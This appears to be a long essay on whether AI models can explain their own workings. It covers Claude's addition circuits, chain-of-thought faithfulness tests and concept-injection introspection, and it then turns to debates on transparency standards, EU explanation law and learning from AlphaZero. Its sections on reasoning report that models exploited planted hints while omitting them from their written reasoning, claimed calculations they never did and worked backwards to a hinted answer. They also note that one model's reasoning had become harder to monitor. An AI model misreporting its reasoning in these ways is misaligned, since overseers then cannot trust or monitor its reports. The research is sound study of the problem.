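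Most of the model's units respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. To find out what the model had done, the researchers trained a second network to imitate its calculations using 30 million "features", few of which are active at any moment. People can often recognise what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. For arithmetic, the researchers could be more exact, because they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. One feature was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and another when the total was near 92.

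They then traced which features had contributed to the output 95, and found two parallel paths. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a total near 92. On the other, which used only the last digits, the 6 and the 9 activated a feature for totals ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path carries a 1, because the rough total already includes the tens.

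The trace came from an imitation of Claude, so it was only a hypothesis about Claude itself. The team tested it by changing the activity inside Claude. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91. By the same logic it should have answered 92, so the explanation is incomplete. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit path working.

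The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. In one list of references, it helped predict the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal, because that volume came out 36 years after 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

They also repeated the trace on the longer conversation in which Claude explained itself and found the same features behind the 95, so Claude had not switched to the school method. Its explanation was right that the 6 and the 9 are combined, but wrong about the carrying and the tens.

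The tracing method gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Kantamneni and Tegmark give a rather different account of addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add using a version of the clock method that the small network used for remainders. The two accounts may be compatible, and neither involves carrying.

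Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why Claude's explanation of how it does sums differs from the method it uses. Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do sums "in its head" without that guidance, and training reinforced whatever methods worked.

### True by coincidence or true because of access

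If another model really did add by carrying and gave the same reply, the reply would be true. But if the model had learned that explanation from schoolbooks, it would have given it whatever its network was doing, so a listener would learn nothing about the network from the reply.

A self-report can thus be false, like Claude's, or it can be true and either grounded or ungrounded. A true report is grounded if it depends on the process it describes, so that it would have changed if the process had been different. It is ungrounded if something other than that process produced it.

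In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a model's description of its own state as introspection only if that state influences the description, a requirement he calls grounding. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to say so is correct but doesn't meet this requirement. The influence must also be internal, which rules out a model that works out what it was doing by rereading its own output, as any other reader could.

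Researchers can expose a false report if they have independent evidence of the process, as they did for 36 + 59. To tell whether a report is grounded, they have to change the process and nothing else, then see whether the report changes too.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after giving the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so this text can be part of the process that produces the answer. That gives us better reason to think it describes the process. But the answer may not depend on the content of the text. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning of Claude models short or put mistakes into it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task.

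Anthropic found a similar mixture by looking inside the network. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it had features active for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to that answer.

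Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning without examining its internal workings. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a complete account of the reasoning would mention the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave language models six kinds of hint and checked whether the models' written reasoning mentioned them. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they did so more often, but their reasoning mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer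 than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The worded hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. Models acknowledged a hint most often when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4 per cent), and least often when it was presented as their own answer from an earlier conversation (35.5 per cent).

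These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the gap may be due to more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as a mention. A second scoring method gave 82.6 per cent overall on the same transcripts. For the hints about a professor, one method gave 53.9 per cent and the other 97.3 per cent.

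Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, because any change to a question can alter a close decision. When Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, models switched to it in about 3 per cent of runs. They switched in only about 11 per cent of runs with the hint about an earlier conversation, so chance could account for a fair share of those switches. That would help to explain why models mentioned this hint least.

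A user who sees only the final answer learns less than one who reads the reasoning. A rough keyword count found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it, though some final answers may leave it out because they are short.

Models also write misleading reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports such cases on standard test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and when asked whether it is shorter.

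Hint tests can show that a model's report leaves out a cause of its answer, but when the report includes the cause, they are poor evidence that the model has access to its own processing. The hint and the answer are both in the text, so an outsider who read them could guess the connection. A model that mentions the hint may be making the same guess, and the tests cannot distinguish a correct guess from a report based on access.

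Someone who only wants to catch misbehaviour may not need to separate them. Baker and colleagues argue that written reasoning can still be very informative for this purpose even if it does not match the internal computation. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey designed an experiment that does test for grounding. He recorded a model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about a word such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that represents the concept. He then added these numbers to the model's activity, about two thirds of the way through its layers, while it answered a new message. In that message, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

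A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Without the requirement on order, a model could identify the concept by reading its own output. In one failed trial, the model answered that it detected nothing, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, where the word made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4.1, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best settings. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where Lindsey had planted nothing. The model received the same message in both kinds of trial, so what it had learned to say about itself could not explain the difference, which depended on the planted activity.

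Most trials still failed. When Lindsey planted "ocean", the model once replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Even the successful replies included details he could not verify, such as how the thought felt. When he planted the reverse of a concept's numbers, the model detected something about as often, but it named words like "mirror" and "Pennsylvania" with no discernible pattern. A single reply can therefore combine a grounded detection with an invented description.

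In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. On the next turn, the model said the word was an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity, the model said the word was its own. This second report depended on an internal state but was false, because Lindsey had chosen the word. So a model can have access to an internal state and still give a false report of what that state caused.

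These tasks are also much simpler than explaining a skill. A model that detects the concept of dust reports only that something is present. It doesn't describe the steps by which it reached an answer, so the result doesn't show that Claude could describe its two paths for addition.

### What the detection depends on

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), written partly by researchers at Anthropic, repeats the experiment on models with public weights. Google's Gemma3-27B reported a planted concept in about 39 per cent of trials and never reported one when none had been planted. An earlier version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, reported one about 40 per cent of the time in both cases. The researchers also tested another model, OLMo, at successive stages of its training. It first distinguished trials with a planted concept from those without one when its developers trained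 it on pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other.

The researchers also identified part of the mechanism. Certain features in Gemma's later layers are active by default and promote the answer "No". A planted concept activates many features in earlier layers, each of which slightly suppresses the "No" features. If the suppression is strong enough, the model outputs "Yes". When the researchers reset the "No" features to their normal level during trials with a planted concept, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the suppressed levels into trials without a planted concept, the model produced false detections up to 25.1 per cent of the time.

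*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reviews several less interesting explanations that critics have proposed. Godet suspected that planting any concept pushes a model towards "yes". In one model, planting a concept raised the chance of a "yes" about as much when the question was whether 1 + 1 = 3 as when it was whether a concept had been planted. Lindsey had tested Opus 4.1 for this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Godet also found that the model did better than chance on a version of the task without a yes-or-no answer. In Gemma, moving the activity in either of two opposite directions sometimes triggered detection, which a push towards "yes" could not explain.

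Lederman and Mahowald suggested that a planted concept may cause the model to assign a low probability to the ordinary text of the conversation, and that the model may report an anomaly for that reason. Their evidence suggests that this explains some of the detections but not all. In those cases, the model's report would still depend on the planted activity, but only through its effect on how probable the text seems. They also found that models often detected an anomaly but made up what it was.

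A model may fail to report a planted concept even when the network contains the information. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and this training may also teach them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity behind refusals from Gemma, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Rivera and Africa trained a model to detect planted concepts, and it detected up to 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms. It named 71.2 per cent correctly, although none had appeared in its training. But a model trained this way might still wrongly say that it carried the 1 when asked how it added two numbers.

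### Comparing a model with an outsider

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's self-reports with outsiders' guesses, and researchers can test models in the same way. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanation of its answer with one from an unrelated model that gave the same answer. A third model uses each explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. Its predictions were better with the first model's own explanation for every family of models in the study. These included Gemma 3, which does not write out its reasoning before answering and so could not have copied its explanation from that reasoning.

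This is evidence that a model's explanations contain information an outsider lacks, but not that the model observed how it reached its answer. An explanation may reveal what the model has learned about the subject, which also affects its other answers. The explanation would then help to predict those answers even if it misdescribed how the model reached the first one.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models trained to produce explanations that matched measurements of a network's internal processes, including what its features respond to. Models learned to explain their own workings more accurately than other models learned to explain them. They matched a simple method based on similar past cases while using only 0.8 per cent of the training examples. But models also explained other networks better when the two were more alike, so part of the advantage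 may come from similarity rather than self-observation. Training also changed how the model behaved, so it was explaining the network as it had been before training.

The program that runs a language model has a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly it picks the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that models could predict their own temperature no better than other models could. This is weak evidence against models having access to their own workings, because the temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. It leaves a trace only in the resulting text, which another model can read just as well.

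## Whether people and networks should be held to the same standard

Claude was wrong about how it had added two numbers, and most of the students who caught balls were wrong about how a catcher's gaze moves. The parity argument is that if people and networks share this fault, it seems unfair to reject a network for being opaque while a person with the same fault decides who gets a loan. The argument's claims about people are hard to dispute, so most critics object to drawing a rule about machines from them.

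### The argument and its target

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, gave the argument its best-known form. One of their targets was a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament. In 2018 the committee called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully. The committee accepted that this might delay some uses of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues replied that human decision-makers don't meet that standard either. Their argument runs:

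1. Human deciders are opaque in the ways that matter.
2. We accept them all the same.
3. Developers can make networks at least as transparent as people.
4. So opacity alone is no ground for refusing networks.

Zerilli and colleagues favour a legal right to an explanation, and object only to regulators who want that explanation to describe a system's inner workings. They also think standards should rise with the stakes. Parole decisions call for regular checks on how well the person or program making them performs, while certifying a film recommendation system once may be enough.

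They support the first premise with psychological research on unconscious prejudice and errors of judgement, and with the way institutions work. One review they cite found that prejudicial publicity about a case affects judges and jurors similarly. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers form much of their view in the first few seconds, so an unshaven applicant has a worse chance than a well-groomed one. Judges publish reasons, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of a witness's credibility, which may be based on the witness's manner.

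### Reasons instead of brain processes

Zerilli and colleagues defend the third premise, which looks false at first because a loan officer can talk and most networks can't. They use a distinction the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew in 1987 between three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance describes what a thing's parts do and how they work together. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and applies wherever this predicts its behaviour well.

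Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Anyone who asks why she stayed in will be satisfied with those reasons, and would learn less from a list of her brain states. Officials explain their decisions in the same way, as when a judge publishes reasons. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that when a network is used for such decisions, people are owed an explanation at this level but not a deeper one.

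A 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues imagined a program that sets the price of car insurance. The program could show a driver how much each factor counted, what share of similar drivers qualified for the cheapest price, or what happened to a similar past customer. It could also show what would have changed the result, such as doing no more than 10 per cent of their driving at night. A second program can often find such changes by varying the inputs and recording the outputs, without anyone interpreting the weights.

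These explanations resemble Mary's less than Zerilli and colleagues suggest. Mary's reasons are her own, but the insurance program has no interest in whether anybody drives at night. The explanation combines a fact about what affects the program's output with the insurer's reason, its wish to charge riskier drivers more.

### Two arguments for asking more of machines

In 2021 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a higher standard for machines than for people. Their example was a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. An automatic system had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle for the aircraft. On the intentional stance, the system believed the nose was too high and decided to lower it. But that explanation omits the design's heavy reliance on one sensor, which engineers needed to know about to prevent another crash. Günther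 and Kasirzadeh add that people can choose and change a machine's design but not a brain's. They conclude that people bear more responsibility for the machine and should by default disclose more about it.

The Boeing example shows that reasons are sometimes not enough. It is less useful for deciding what to ask about a neural network, because engineers wrote the rules that Boeing's system followed, and nobody had to interpret trained weights to find that it relied on one sensor. A bank can likewise disclose what information its network receives, what data it learned from and how the bank tested it, but not the method the network learned if nobody knows it.

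Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument is about networks that can't be explained in terms of beliefs. They imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One of its decisive features might be *x*₁⁷ · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅ / *x*₂³, where each *x* is a pixel's value. Anyone can calculate this number, but it doesn't correspond to any ordinary belief about dogs. Even if the network would have output "dog" had the second pixel been blue, knowing this won't help anyone predict its output for the next picture, so Dennett's stance doesn't apply. A simpler model might imitate the network in familiar terms, but nobody could check whether the imitation was faithful without already understanding the feature.

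If they are right, the third premise is false for some networks. It is unclear how many, because researchers have since found features inside language models that people can recognise, including the ones Claude used for its sum. The objection is also weaker for a network whose inputs already mean something, such as income and debts. Some human experts are in much the same position as the dog detector. Chicken sexers, for example, seem to recognise the rare types by a resemblance to past cases that they can't describe.

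Günther and Kasirzadeh say that explanations of such networks must come from the design. But the number of layers and the training method don't explain why this picture produced that output. So where the stakes are high, their argument seems to lead back to the committee's position, which is to wait.

### Human opacity is familiar

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that networks are as transparent as people, but he still rejects holding them to the same standard. He argues that we tolerate opacity in people because the hidden processes are stable, much the same in everyone, and safe. Networks, by contrast, learn from different data for different purposes, and developers replace them quickly. Hill gives an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, who fear that an AI might fulfil its instructions in some strange way that destroys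 humanity, such as turning the universe into paper clips. He sees no such risk in the hidden thinking of a human official.

He also gives the more ordinary example of discrimination. People will go on discriminating in predictable ways, but a network may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. A lender's network might mark people down for a combination of phone model and time of day that happens to pick out one ethnic group, and no inspector would know to look for it.

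Hill denies that this is a double standard. If new kinds of human appeared that varied and changed as quickly as AI systems do, he would not trust them with decisions either. KataGo supports his general point, because no human player who could beat professionals would keep losing large rings of stones to an amateur's method. But his argument is much weaker for a program that only outputs a credit score than for one that can act freely. If the problem is that networks fail in unfamiliar ways, transparency is one remedy and searching for the failures is another, which is how researchers found KataGo's.

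### Giving a reason as making a promise

In 2022, Uwe Peters accepted that people often invent their reasons, but argued that giving a reason also changes what they do next. In a follow-up to the experiments with swapped photographs, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it when they saw the same pair again. When Thomas Strandberg and colleagues misled people about which policy they had supported, their attitudes shifted toward that policy. The shift was still there a week later, especially in those who had argued for the position.

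Suppose a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with less, her colleagues will complain, so she has a motive to make experience count from now on. Even if the reason was false when she gave it, it may become true of her later decisions. A program that explains a network's outputs has no such effect on the network. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices.

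This difference is real, but it doesn't help the applicant she has already rejected. The photograph experiments also suggest that an invented reason can become a real preference, which makes a person more predictable without making the preference any better. Because others seldom accuse people of inconsistency, Peters infers that people's stated reasons are fairly reliable. But rejected applicants rarely see anyone else's file, so they could not detect much inconsistency. Peters knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

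### One loan, refused twice

Suppose that Ana asks a bank for €10,000. She earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 of it towards existing debts, and has been in her job for eight months. A loan officer refuses, saying that her repayments are too high and her job too recent. At another bank, a network puts her chance of failing to repay at 12 per cent, and the bank's limit is 8. (All the figures are invented.)

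The second bank can change one entry at a time and run the network again. If Ana's repayments were €600, the estimate would fall to 7 per cent and she would get the loan. If she had been in her job for two years, it would fall only to 10 per cent and she would still be refused. If the bank puts this in a letter, it has met the parity standard and arguably done better than the officer, who may not know whether more time in the job would have changed his mind.

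Suppose the bank changes only Ana's postcode and the estimate falls to 7.5 per cent. Then the letter was true but left out her postcode, which had counted against her. The officer may also have reacted to her address, or to her accent, but nobody can repeat that interview with one detail changed. Investigators can send matched pairs of applicants to many officers, but they would learn how officers decide in general, not why Ana was refused.

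Under a higher standard, the bank would also have to disclose that the network receives postcodes, say why, and report how its estimates compare with what borrowers in different areas did. The bank could do all this without anyone understanding the weights. The two sides are close here, because Zerilli and colleagues agree that decision-makers should be as transparent about a decision as they easily can. The bank can easily test how a postcode affects the network's estimate but can't run that test on the officer, so the same principle requires more disclosure from the bank that uses the network.

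Ana can use the explanation to plan as well as to check whether the refusal was fair. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outcomes. Someone who doesn't know what counts in decisions about jobs, loans or university places can't plan for them, even if every decision is accurate and unbiased. An officer who refuses to give reasons does the same harm, so Vaassen can demand explanations without holding machines to a special standard. He doesn't ask for the mechanism, since a person can use a volume knob without knowing how it is connected to the loudspeaker.

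To help Ana plan, though, an explanation has to remain true. She might spend a year reducing her repayments to €600, but by then the bank may have retrained its network, and the new version may reject her. The bank could prevent this by promising to lend if she meets the condition within a year. That promise would be the kind of commitment that Peters thinks people make when they give reasons.

### The proposed differences

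Being built alike helps people guess what an officer might have overlooked or resented. The best reply is that they overrate these guesses. Emma Young (2022) reports on work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who suggest that people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they mistakenly believe they understand how humans decide. Someone who imagines being the officer may mistake their own plausible train of thought for the officer's. But the guesses can still be useful if they are right about the rough limits of what a person would do, which is all Hill needs.

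Ana can also question an officer. The bank can answer many questions better about the network, because it can test what the network would have decided with different figures, while the officer can only estimate what he would have decided. But if Ana tells the officer that half of her debt will be paid off next month, he can see that this matters and change his decision. If the form has no box for this, it can't affect the network's output, however clearly the bank explains that output. A chatbot attached to the network wouldn't help, since it might give a fluent answer unconnected with the calculation. The bank could have a person review disputed cases, if that person has the time and authority to overrule the network.

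When many lenders use the same system, they repeat its mistakes. Suppose three loan officers each wrongly refuse 5 per cent of good applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all three refuse a given good applicant is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If three banks use identical copies of a network with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 20. Real officers share prejudices, so the gap is smaller in practice. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also reach millions, as a supreme court's do, and that wide reach only raises the stakes. That is fair, but supreme courts publish long reasons, so the comparison supports asking more of a widely used network than of one loan officer. A developer who fixes a fault in a network can also fix it in every copy at once, although KataGo's developers found that a repair may not cover new versions of the same problem.

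People can be held accountable for their decisions. An officer can lose his job, and a judge can face disgrace. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need such threats because their motives can lead them astray, which isn't true of a machine. This covers only deterrence, and Ana may also want somebody to admit the mistake and put it right. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) holds that humans can bear moral responsibility and machines can't. The best reply is that the bank can answer for its network, as it would for a faulty cash machine. Putting an employee in charge may not be enough because, as Wood and Rebera note, overseers may not understand the system or may defer to it too readily.

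The last difference favours networks, because testers can run them as often as they like. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases. A computer might process them in minutes, while an officer who handles 1,000 applications a year would need 30 years. The bank can't count wrong refusals without knowing who would have repaid, but it can test for some faults without that information, for instance by changing only the postcode in a million files to see whether the network's decisions change. It has to repeat such tests whenever it retrains the network, whereas an officer changes little from one day to the next.

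These differences justify asking for different evidence from networks than from people. For a network, that means tests on altered cases, a record of what it learned from, and a named person who can reconsider a refusal. None of the differences requires a general rule that machines must be more transparent than people.

### Genuine skill without permission to use it

The parity argument is more successful when the question is whether a skill is genuine. A chicken sexer who sorts live chicks with 98 per cent accuracy has a real skill, even if she can't say how she recognises the rare types. So the lack of an explanation doesn't by itself show that a network has no skill. This holds even if networks are less transparent than people and their hidden processes don't resemble ours. But it doesn't show that any particular network is skilled, because the network may be relying on a copyright tag.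 Finding out whether a skill is genuine takes the same kinds of test for people and networks.

Even proven skill doesn't give a person or a network the right to decide. Chesterman (2020), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, accepts that good results can justify using a medicine that nobody understands, but he thinks court decisions are different. His main example is Eric Loomis, whom police in Wisconsin arrested after a drive-by shooting in 2013. Loomis denied taking part and pleaded guilty to lesser charges. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison, partly because a program called COMPAS had rated him a high risk. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could find out how the program produced its scores, because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

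The company in Loomis's case kept its method secret, and a court could have ordered it to disclose the method. Chesterman is also concerned with networks whose method nobody can disclose. He thinks opacity may let bad decisions go uncorrected, may hide decisions based on forbidden grounds such as race, and may make some decisions illegitimate even when they are correct. Measuring accuracy helps catch bad decisions, and changing one detail of a case at a time helps reveal forbidden grounds. Neither would let Loomis challenge the reasoning behind a ruling. Juries are a difficult case for this view because they give no reasons, yet most people in countries that use them accept their verdicts. Their authority probably comes from how courts choose them and how narrow a question they answer, so reasons can't be the only source of authority.

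### Explanations owed to the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power instead of individual decisions. He defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Governments do this when they use software to decide on visas, and social media companies do it when they use software to remove posts. He thinks that power, even in the hands of people with good aims, is in tension with individual freedom, equality and collective self-rule, so those who hold it must have a right to it and use it by proper procedures. Reasonably competent members of the community must also be able to determine that both conditions are met, which they can't do if the powerful don't explain how they decide.

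The explanation is therefore owed to the whole community, not just to Ana. She might be content with her letter while the public still did not know whether a lender was shutting out whole districts. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. Previously, nobody could do that without going through legislatures or courts.

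*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) attributes to Lazar the view that those who govern by computer must reveal the rules for decisions and show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for a network, because its operators would have to rule out the network's use of shortcuts, perhaps with a mechanistic explanation.

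Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision are better served by understanding why the decision is correct than by knowing how the algorithm reached it. Ana's repayments might justify the refusal whatever happened inside the network. Courts hold judges to a similar standard. But a sound justification for one refusal can hide a pattern of unfair treatment. A bank that enforces its limit on repayments only against people from certain districts can still justify every refusal.

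Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calls opacity itself a defect of legitimacy. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that those with power over them exercise it rightfully. He argues that people who can't tell why a system acted have no good grounds for that belief, and that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to them. He draws a comparison with social media companies, which let far more people publish, though the public still asked why a few firms should set the rules for speech.

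The public may accept a biased system because its owner advertises well, or reject a fair one out of prejudice. Abiri is right that governments need public acceptance if people are to cooperate, but acceptance alone can't show that a system deserves it. His remedies are useful both for gaining acceptance and for deserving it, and they don't require anyone to trace every output. Where tracing is impossible, he would have operators publish stable principles for what the system will and won't do, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and review any decision that someone objects to.

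### What EU law requires

European law already gives someone in Ana's position a right to an explanation. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in Austria in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

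The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied so that people can tell which of their personal data it used.

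The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, as the second bank did when it altered Ana's repayments. Handing over a complicated formula is not enough. If a company claims that the information includes a trade secret, it must tell an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

The Court thus asks for roughly the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But this right applies only to automated decisions, so it doesn't help an applicant whom a loan officer refuses on his own judgement. In that respect the law holds machines to a higher standard.

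Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when someone relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. Because Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, it may have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

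## Moves and proofs that work before anyone understands them

Ana can ask the bank for reasons because its decision affects her life, but nobody has a similar claim on a chess program or on whoever discovers a theorem. In chess and mathematics, people can also often establish that an answer is right without knowing how anyone found it, so it is less obvious what they would gain from an explanation.

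### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess players learned from AlphaZero before anyone had explained its play, by studying its games and noticing habits such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for new ideas inside the network instead, arguing that people who study the games mostly find what their existing ideas prepare them to see.

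They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves, so each position was likely to involve something learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search favoured and several lines it had rejected, and recorded the activity in a late layer of the network at every step. That activity is a list of 16,384 numbers, *z*. The researchers then looked for a second list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that made *v* · *z* higher along the favoured line than along the rejected ones. To calculate *v* · *z*, they multiplied the two lists entry by entry and added up the results. Such a list *v* represents a "concept", meaning something that the favoured line has more of or, if the comparison is reversed, something that it avoids.

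Many of these lists fitted only a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in less than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on the rest, then compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the weaker version played the remaining concepts as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of ordinary training.

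The last filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from games between strong humans. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on the human games. Fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates passed both filters. The novelty filter is indirect, because a grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

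Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to find the right moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, saw AlphaZero's moves, and tried again with other positions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side of the board. All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after seeing its solutions.

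Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. Some of the improvement may also have come from getting used to the puzzles, since a player who has just seen several strange retreats will start looking for more. The score measured agreement with AlphaZero, so it doesn't show that the players went on to win more games.

Still, the grandmasters learned something from the program although it gave them no reasons. Like chicken sexers, they learned from examples and corrections, and what they learned may have been partly tacit. Been Kim, one of the researchers, doubts that learning this way would be enough in other fields. In an extract from journalist Grace Huckins's book, published by MIT Technology Review and summarised by 72news.ru, Kim accepts that chess puzzles have no obvious counterpart in science. She also thinks that scientists would hardly be content to solve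 problems by a method they could not explain to colleagues.

### What Go players picked up

Professional Go players have run a much larger, uncontrolled version of this experiment since AlphaGo played move 37. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. The moves improved markedly after programs overtook people. Professionals also played more moves that had never appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before.

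One objection is that the players were copying programs. Programs often invade a corner of the board very early, at a point that teachers used to warn against, and professionals soon began doing the same. A player can memorise such a sequence from a program without knowing why it works, and it will still count as new if no human had played it before. The grades also came from a program, so they would rise as people imitated programs, even if they didn't understand the moves.

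Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 professional moves and found the largest gains early in the game, where memorising is easiest. This fits the objection that players were only memorising moves. But opponents soon leave the memorised sequence, and a player who had learned only the moves would not know how to continue. By the middle of a game almost every position is new, so improvement there is better evidence of understanding. Professionals probably copied a good deal and understood some of it, but their moves improved whether or not they understood them.

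### The four-colour theorem

A Go player can be satisfied with a move that wins, but mathematicians traditionally expect a proof both to establish that a statement is true and to let a reader see why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, published a proof that established its result without fully letting readers see why it was true.

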